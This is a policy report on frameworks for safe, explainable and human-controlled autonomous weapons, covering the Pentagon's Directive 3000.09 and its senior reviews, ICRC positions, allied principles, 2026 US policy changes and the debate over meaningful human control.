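# Frameworks for safe and explainable autonomy in weapon systems, and how they have been assessed

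## Weapons that select targets, and what a safety framework for them must cover

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets (applies force to them) without further action by a human operator. The US Department of Defense uses this definition in its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, uses nearly the same one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The definition depends on what is left for a person to do, so a weapon can meet it with crude technology. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because whoever steps on one sets it off, at a moment no soldier chose. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software,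 according to an ICRC text on the Derechos website. Newer weapons raise harder questions, because militaries are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to targeting, developing swarms, and using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets.

Militaries have practical reasons to want such weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an incoming missile leaves a ship's crew seconds to respond. US officials also argue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated identification and engagement can let forces hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. The ICRC worries that the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or human being will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Governments, engineers and humanitarian bodies have therefore proposed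 rules and designs for keeping these weapons lawful, predictable, explainable and under human control.

### One engagement, from activation to strike

Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. To use a weapon of this kind, a commander first decides to attack radars in some area over some period, and an operator activates the weapon. A sensor then detects a signal, which is a radar emission for the Harpy but may be heat, shape, movement, sound or weight for other weapons. Software compares the signal with a target profile, a general description of the kind of object its users want to strike. If the two match, the software selects that particular emitter. The weapon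 then attacks it, and afterwards someone has to find out what it hit.

People can intervene at several points. Before activation, they can restrict where and for how long the weapon operates and what types of target it can attack. They can allow it to attack only targets an operator has picked, or they can watch while it selects targets and stop it if something goes wrong. After a strike, they can only learn from it.

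A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US munition that circles before it strikes, an operator flew the munition and chose the target, and the guidance system could pursue that target even after the data link failed. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets by itself, but an operator can halt it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. The Pentagon treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, perhaps because human supervision can be limited in practice. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), a human's ability to monitor and react to what Phalanx does falls far short of the machine's.

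Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a person formally decides whether to attack. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), one such system, Israel's Gospel, uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike. The ICRC leaves such software out of its definition of autonomous weapons, but its guidance on military AI lists it as a danger in its own right. Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can lead an officer to formally approve strikes while exercising little judgment.

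Writers often describe these arrangements as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but the phrases are imprecise. The Congressional Research Service uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human in the loop, whereas *Warfare* uses it for those with a human on the loop.

### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not civilians, and also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target or giving a warning.

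With an autonomous weapon, time passes between the human judgment and the strike. A military radar will almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour after activation, but by then a house that troops were using as a command post may hold only the family that owns it, and a soldier may have surrendered. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. It also holds that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it operates, and that they can do so only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

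This reasoning assumes that an attack legally begins when a person activates the weapon, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement but answers that the law requires human assessments, and that nobody is there to make them after activation. The demand is also less radical than it may seem, because the current debate is about going beyond what militaries already do. By the ICRC's own account, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

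### Civilian components in military use

Software that recognises objects in images is a dual-use technology, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. A self-driving car needs it to find pedestrians and stop lights, and a weapon can use very similar software, trained on different pictures, to find vehicles. A company that improves the software for cars also helps to advance it for weapons, whether or not it wants to.

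Clearview AI's face recogniser shows how easily technology built from everyday data can be put to military use. The company collected images of faces that people had posted online for ordinary reasons, including, it claims, two billion from Russian social media. It then offered its system to Ukraine during the war with Russia. Nobody has specified how Ukraine would use it, but Wood and colleagues think the likely tasks include identifying the dead, picking out possible enemy combatants and screening people at checkpoints. The system barely changes when it moves to military use, but the consequences of a false match become more serious.

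Safety methods also pass from civilian to military systems. In June 2018 the ICRC (2019) brought together experts in autonomy and robotics to learn from civilian autonomous systems how people might keep control of weapons. But a good record on public roads is weak evidence of how a system will perform in war, where an enemy deliberately hacks, deceives and disrupts equipment. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

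### The criteria, and the failures behind them

Proposals for governing these weapons differ in wording, but the same criteria keep coming back.

| Criterion | What it requires | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | People decide on the use of force and can limit its effects | A strike that nobody weighed |
| Predictability | Those responsible can foresee what the system will do in the conditions of its use | A working weapon that hits something its user never considered |
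| Reliability | The system performs its function consistently | A fault in a sensor, fuse or program |
| Explainability | The relevant people can understand why the system produced an output | Trust in a result that nobody can question |
| Traceability | Investigators can reconstruct data, design and actions | An error that recurs because nobody finds its source |
| Ability to switch off | Operators can halt the system in time | One mistake that turns into many |
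| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the outcome | Harm without consequences, and so little reason for care |

A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. A landmine, for example, often reliably explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but its user cannot predict whether that will be a soldier or a child. Unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, can therefore happen without any malfunction.

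It is hard to judge a weapon's reliability from the figures manufacturers publish. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an image recogniser trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this equals less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive film frames. Neither figure measures how often the missile selects the wrong vehicle.

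Explainability is the most contested of the criteria. The ICRC argues that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output is in effect firing blind, which would make the weapon unlawful. One objection is that a gunner also relies on probabilities, and that an opaque recogniser with a long test record may be safer than a transparent one that errs more. The ICRC replies, in the case of complex swarms, that probabilities based on anticipated conditions do not let a commander reasonably foresee the effects. The disagreement is therefore about whether knowing the error rate can replace understanding the cause, which depends a good deal on how closely the test conditions resemble the fighting.

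Accountability is contentious for another reason. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. *Warfare* gives the obvious answer, that a person chose to use the weapon and can answer for that choice, but also notes that it may seem unfair to blame that person for behaviour nobody could have predicted. On this view, accountability depends on predictability, so a framework that neglects predictability will struggle to provide accountability.

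### The dispute over definitions

There is no objective standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), and most scholars treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The question became urgent in Washington in June 2026, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

Tan thinks the existing terms need tightening more than replacing, and questions the phrase "specific target group". The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select such a group, for example a particular formation of tanks, instead of selecting each tank. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. This raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks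 that supposedly belonged to the group. If they do, it becomes unclear whether anyone still selected those targets, and whether the commander is responsible for an unlawful strike.

The Pentagon's glossary already answers part of this. It excludes general classes of target and specific types, such as one model of tank, so an order to attack any tank in the area would not qualify. The glossary gives no rule for when a group that has broken up stops being a group, so Tan's case for an update seems right on this point.

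Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. They note that the Pentagon's test is based on the functions of selecting and engaging targets, and doesn't require a munition to perform them. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through software called Delta. Bondar and Mande expect software of this kind to soon choose targets and order strikes without an operator. They would therefore extend the definition to any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets once activated. Otherwise, they argue, the safeguards would cover the drone but not the software that chooses its target.

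The argument is strong for software that acts alone. It is less clear for their further claim that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Gospel's recommendations can lead to a kill, but a person approves the strike, so Gospel fits this broader description but not their formal definition. It is uncertain how soon the difference will matter. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that revised US targeting doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

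Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that any single definition can suit every purpose. They find the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions too broad for most purposes because, read literally, they cover attack dogs and perhaps a propaganda chatbot that picks out and messages foreign civilians. Government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed in 2026 on a similar definition that adds loss of life, which Lundgren and Wood also call too broad. They consider narrower definitions worse. Some writers require an autonomous weapon to be able to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that militaries could almost certainly not test such a weapon adequately, so its use would be unlawful and the definition would imply a ban without any separate argument for one. Britain's defence ministry once required a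 grasp of "higher-level intent", a standard so demanding that the ministry could truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons.

To address this, they propose a broad base definition that covers only machines, including those that are temporarily broken. Each user would then add terms as needed for the level of autonomy, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon operates in a swarm. They also recommend naming the steps at which the machine acts alone, using the military sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This approach would help negotiators notice when they are talking about different weapons, but they would still have to decide which weapons to restrict, and states that disagree about that would probably also disagree about which terms to add.

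Wood and colleagues raise a related objection to the word "AI", which groups together systems that fail in different ways. A face recogniser may misidentify members of some ethnic groups more often than others. Primer's software for summarising intercepted Russian speech is less likely to have that fault, but it could mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Software that ranks people as targets tempts officers to leave a moral decision to it, while the main concern with a missile that selects a vehicle in its last seconds of flight is whether it will select the right one. A rule about "military AI" would also cover software that schedules aircraft maintenance, but it would not cover landmines.

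Differences in how an operator's role is described can change which Pentagon rules apply to a weapon. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must approve each engagement. If approval is always necessary, the Altius is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review, in which top officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If the operator only supervises, it is an autonomous weapon and needs that review, unless it serves one of a few exempt purposes, such as defending a base against incoming missiles.

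Tan infers that autonomy lies partly in the choice to let a system act alone. The Department of Defense is stricter. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous operation, so careful use by operators would not exempt a weapon that has one. The ICRC's proposed treaty would add no new rules for an Altius that waits for approval, but it would ban one that selects and attacks people by itself.

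### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Official texts establish what a government has committed to do, and treaty negotiations and disputes with suppliers reveal which limits states and companies will accept, but none of these shows that a limit works. Conceptual argument can expose a contradiction, or a definition that decides the question in advance, but finding an error rate requires tests. A simulation shows how a design performs under conditions its programmers thought to include, and an engineering trial adds real sensors and weather. An enemy will look for conditions that both left out. Experiments with volunteers can measure automation bias with some precision, although people sitting safely at a screen may not behave like a tired crew under fire.

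Records of weapons in use are the most relevant evidence and the hardest to check. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack. Outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people as possible targets, mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous, but in the same passage they write that no country has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

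## What national rules require, and what reviews of those rules found

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The latest published version took effect on January 25, 2023. The Pentagon's announcement, carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), describes the core of the policy as unchanged and attributes the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment.

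US policy allows the military to develop and use weapons that attack without a human decision, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although news reports often treat the directive as a ban on them. The directive governs how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves such weapons. It is an internal order, so it binds the Pentagon but not the CIA, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

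### The terms of Directive 3000.09

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not itself a weapon. It therefore seems not to cover decision-support software, even when that software proposes the targets.

The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each shot. A US government white paper of August 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends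 a Harpy against enemy radars could satisfy the requirement without seeing the radars it attacks.

The flexibility is sensible because the planners of a strike on a building may have days to deliberate, while a crew under missile attack does not, and one fixed level of human involvement would not suit both. But the phrase by itself rules out very little, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given weapon meets it.

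The rules on time and place are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If its radio link has also failed, it can only end the engagement, and engineers can test whether it does. But the directive sets no maximum period or area. It would allow a weapon to hunt for twelve hours across a province if the commander intended that, which the ICRC would find far too loose.

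On explainability, the Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It never defines the relevant personnel. They could be the engineers who trained an image recogniser, the officials who tested it or the soldier who launches the weapon. Operators get a separate and more modest guarantee, an interface that they can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a screen could show that the sensor works and that the weapon is tracking something, without showing why the software took that something for a missile launcher. (Whether a fuller explanation would help the soldier is a question for experiments.)

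The directive also applies the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, to any AI in a weapon:

- *Responsible*: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
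- *Reliable*: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

The directive sets no numerical limits for these requirements. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a military could achieve by never firing. That seems reasonable, but it leaves "acceptable" undefined. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the policy's strictness depends heavily on figures that are not in the directive.

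### One weapon through the senior review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that can circle over a 20-by-20-kilometre area for an hour, find truck-mounted missile launchers and attack them without human approval, because jamming will probably have cut its radio link.

The Army must first classify the weapon. The drone would be semi-autonomous if an operator selected a particular battery of launchers beforehand. But its order is to hunt for a type of launcher, which does not count as selecting a target group, so it is autonomous. Adding a second mode, in which an operator approves each attack, would not exempt the drone from the review, although the directive's flow chart is slightly less strict. The chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, which might cover a drone whose autonomous mode the Army promises to keep switched off.

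Next come the exemptions. Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, these cover:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

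The Army's drone searches for targets and destroys them, so it fits none of these exemptions. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the widest, and it was not in the 2012 version. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, it is not limited to local defence against sudden or massed attacks. It excludes people as targets, but a boat with people aboard can arguably count as equipment.

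The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone before formal development begins. A working group of lawyers, testers and military planners supports them. At this stage they mostly check the design and the plans. They would have to be satisfied that the drone stays within its assigned square and hour, that it breaks off if it cannot, and that the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to fuel lorries and buses. They also need a credible test plan that allows for an enemy who uses decoys, a plan for following the ethical principles, and a preliminary legal review.

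If the Army builds the drone, it must return for another review before fielding it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment now replaces the research under secretary, and plans are no longer enough. Trials must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it behaves in unintended ways. The reviewers must also verify that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor changes in the drone's data and surroundings, and that lawyers have completed their review. Neither review's list of things to verify includes explainability, which is covered only indirectly, through the ethical principle of traceability.

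An approval covers only the weapon and the uses that the officials reviewed. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt command vehicles in towns, the change in targets and surroundings would probably require both reviews again. A software update could also require them, but only if it changes the algorithms "substantially", and the directive gives no test for that.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. A waiver applies only to the section on senior reviews and the paragraph that requires them. It does not cover the rules on testing or each service's separate duty to carry out a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year also requires the Pentagon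 to notify Congress of any waiver.

### What a legal review can miss

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy, which the directive extends to semi-autonomous weapons as well. Reviewers generally check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it can be aimed at a lawful target with acceptable accuracy.

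A targeting system can pass such a review and still be used unlawfully. Using the Army's drone might be lawful over a desert where the only large vehicles belong to the enemy, but unlawful over a market town. A lawyer reviewing the design cannot know whether a future attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target and the military advantage expected at the time.

An autonomous weapon carries out judgments that someone fixed earlier in its target profile, confidence threshold, and limits of time and area. A reviewer who approves the machine without those settings has left out a large part of what decides whether it will strike lawfully. A rifle is different because the soldier makes a judgment at each shot. Soldiers can still murder civilians with a rifle that passed its review, but other rules deal with that. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in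 keeping with the law of war and with its testing and approval.

The gap is wider for decision-support systems. Reviewers might find software that recommends buildings to attack acceptable when an analyst spends half an hour on each one. If a headquarters under pressure later cuts that to a minute, most of the check that made the system acceptable is gone, but nothing obviously triggers a new review because the code hasn't changed. Some states might not review the software at all, because it is debatable whether a program that only makes recommendations is a weapon or a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36.

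Legal review is therefore necessary but fairly narrow in scope. It becomes more useful if reviewers attach conditions to their approval, such as permitted surroundings and a minimum time for human checks, and commanders must follow them.

### Britain, NATO and Australia on the same criteria

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is a directive for applying five principles the ministry had published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), by Kate Devitt and colleagues, resulted from a 2019 workshop in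 Canberra. It is a technical report by defence scientists and others, and does not bind the Australian forces.

| Criterion | United States | Britain | NATO | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Command responsibility, backed by education about the system |
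| Explainability | Technology explainable by relevant personnel | Systems and outputs that relevant individuals appropriately understand | Appropriately understandable and transparent applications | One of the topics under traceability |
| Reliability | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | Demonstrable reliability, robustness and security | Testing within defined uses, over the whole life cycle | Test and evaluation, as one basis for trust |
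| Ability to switch off | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Defined means of human control throughout a system's life | Disengagement or deactivation after unintended behaviour | A question for each project: how is the AI controlled? |
| Who decides | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | A responsible senior officer in each defence organisation, with graver risks going higher | Each member state | Project managers and commanders |

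The rules in the first three columns depend heavily on the word "appropriate". Britain has at least explained what it might mean. Human involvement could be real-time supervision, or limits that people set before the system starts. This is close to the American position and far from requiring a person to approve each strike.

The American directive is the most specific about procedure. It names the offices that must approve a weapon and makes limits on time and area a condition of approval. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. But a framework about AI can exclude an air-defence gun that runs on simple rules, which the American directive does cover. NATO's principles resemble the Pentagon's, but the alliance leaves their application mostly to its members.

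Devitt and colleagues provide tools for an ordinary project team, which the others mostly lack. The team uses a checklist and a risk matrix to work through each ethical risk and decide who will deal with it. Teams on higher-risk projects also write a legal and ethical assurance plan. The weakness is that a team can complete all of these and carry on regardless, because the method gives no outside official the power to stop it.

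### Critics, a defender and the missing record

Human Rights Watch reviewed the reissued American directive in February 2023 and found it inadequate. The group campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, so it was bound to object to a policy that permits such weapons once officials approve them. Still, much in the text supports its criticism. The directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", its exemptions grew in 2023, and a single official can waive the senior review.

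Michael Horowitz, who had the task of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, told NOTUS for its June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his team drafted the current version to adapt to new technologies. He was not especially worried about a rewrite, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. This is a good argument about some failures, such as a drone attacking friendly troops or missing the enemy, which no commander wants. It is weaker for harm to foreign civilians, which affects the military less. Horowitz himself thinks Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

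Records of actual reviews would help to settle who is right, but hardly any are public. In March 2019 the Pentagon reportedly stated that no weapon had yet needed senior review, which would mean the process had gone more than six years without a case. This could be because no programme had come close to needing review, or because programme managers designed their weapons to avoid it. In the second case, the requirement would have restrained them even though no review took place.

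Since then the Pentagon has said less. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Tan, in Just Security, knows of no report that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct Pentagon statement that it has not. Some members of Congress may know more, because a law for the 2025 fiscal year requires the defense secretary to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

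There is better evidence about the ethical principles. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort to turn the principles into tools and procedures. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of that work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the auditors found 29 of the 64 efforts incomplete as of April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts described difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

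GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for surveillance and planning. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

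Ten projects are too few to give a failure rate for weapons, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also notes that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. But when an autonomous weapon needs senior review, the reviewers must verify that monitoring is in place before the weapon is fielded. The unfinished plan is probably the more worrying finding, because officials have to check a weapon against the Pathway, and nearly half of the work the Pathway calls for was not complete.

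Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would accept some of this for the sake of speed. In a January speech, he argued that the danger of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts there is such a trade-off, and told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should count as the same thing. Testing shows soldiers what a system can and cannot do, which they need to know to use it well. Daniels seems right about testing, which a force would want even if it cared only about winning. A council charter is harder to defend on those grounds. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, on the council and on staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22.

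### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets before the White House ordered any change to the directive. Officials approved the new text in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, a chapter on the future envisages AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and warns that faster warfare and enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

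This forecast does not authorize fielding any weapon, since a new autonomous weapon would still have to meet the directive's requirements. But planners consider doctrine when they train and buy equipment. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the revision as the result of several years of exercises, wargames and other work. The public cannot read it, and the only openly available edition dates from 2018.

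President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It set a 90-day deadline, September 3, for updating the directive and requires a review every year. Annual review is easy to defend if, as Republican Senator Mike Rounds expects, any policy on this technology will be out of date within six months.

Under the memorandum, an official could write a careful new directive or one that treats the second senior review as an unnecessary barrier. The directive must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires rigorous testing, accountable commanders, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The policy does not require explainability,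 and the memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared the second outcome. In a letter of June 12, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by June 26. Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including from decision-support systems, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. The most original question concerned sabotage, in which an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally closes its bases to American forces. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week.

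The Pentagon said publicly that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An official also told NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that this has always been the case when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but the department could drop a practice more easily than a written requirement.

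By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a new directive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone efforts under one headquarters by October 2027. A November 30 memo set dates for issuing implementation guidance, creating new careers in robotics and choosing a commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes these milestones in some detail and mentions no new directive.

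An unpublished update to the directive could still exist. The Pentagon did not publicise its April doctrine, and when it changes the directive, the law requires it to notify only the congressional defence committees, within 30 days. Most likely, though, the update is late and the 2023 text still applies.

### What Congress might write into law

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, waivers, approvals and deployments. On June 8, 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed tried to go further by introducing the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act. In their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), they accept that competition with China and Russia demands speed but argue that care must accompany it. Two days after the act was introduced, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence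 bill for the 2027 fiscal year that largely followed their language on autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But according to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks unless people exercise appropriate levels of judgment. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

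The rule on planning would fill a gap, because the directive does not cover software that helps plan strikes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Hudson Institute analyst Clark links the proposals to the Pentagon's heavy use of such software in the war in Iran and interprets them as a demand for some kind of governance over it.

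Section 917 of the Senate bill may have the opposite effect. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that exists to field drones quickly would then have a large say in whether they are ready. The directive gives the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation a separate role in judging readiness, and the section's effect would depend heavily on whether the director kept that role. The section appeared only in the Senate's version, and by early December support for the new command in the defence bill looked tenuous, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported.

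None of these provisions was law by then. If the rule on human judgment passes, the Pentagon could no longer remove that requirement from attack planning by rewriting a directive. But it could still largely decide what the rule means, because the bill borrows the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what that judgment involves.

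## Arguments about what human control means

The main rival to the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on legal reviews. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

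Article 36 (2016) later based the idea on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signals, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The group uses "meaningful" for a threshold somewhere above button-pressing, and leaves its exact position for states to negotiate. Critics call the word vague. Article 36 answers that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody specifies what control they require. That is true, but it also concedes that most of the work remains to be done. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think the ambiguity was useful because it made dialogue between states easier, though they too found many substantive issues unsettled. (UN negotiators now speak of "context-appropriate" judgment and control.)

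Article 36's legal argument depends on the words "individual attacks". IHL's duties for planners apply to each attack separately, though one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. If a weapon searched for targets across a province for a week and its commander called the whole week one attack, a single decision would replace the many that the law requires, even though no rule had changed. The group wants states to affirm human control partly to prevent the meaning of "attack" from being broadened in this way.

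Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies human control to the selection and engagement of targets. Taken strictly, this standard would exclude every autonomous weapon, because such weapons by definition select and engage targets themselves. Requiring control over an attack is less demanding, since a commander could judge the attack as a whole and let the machine choose which radar to strike.

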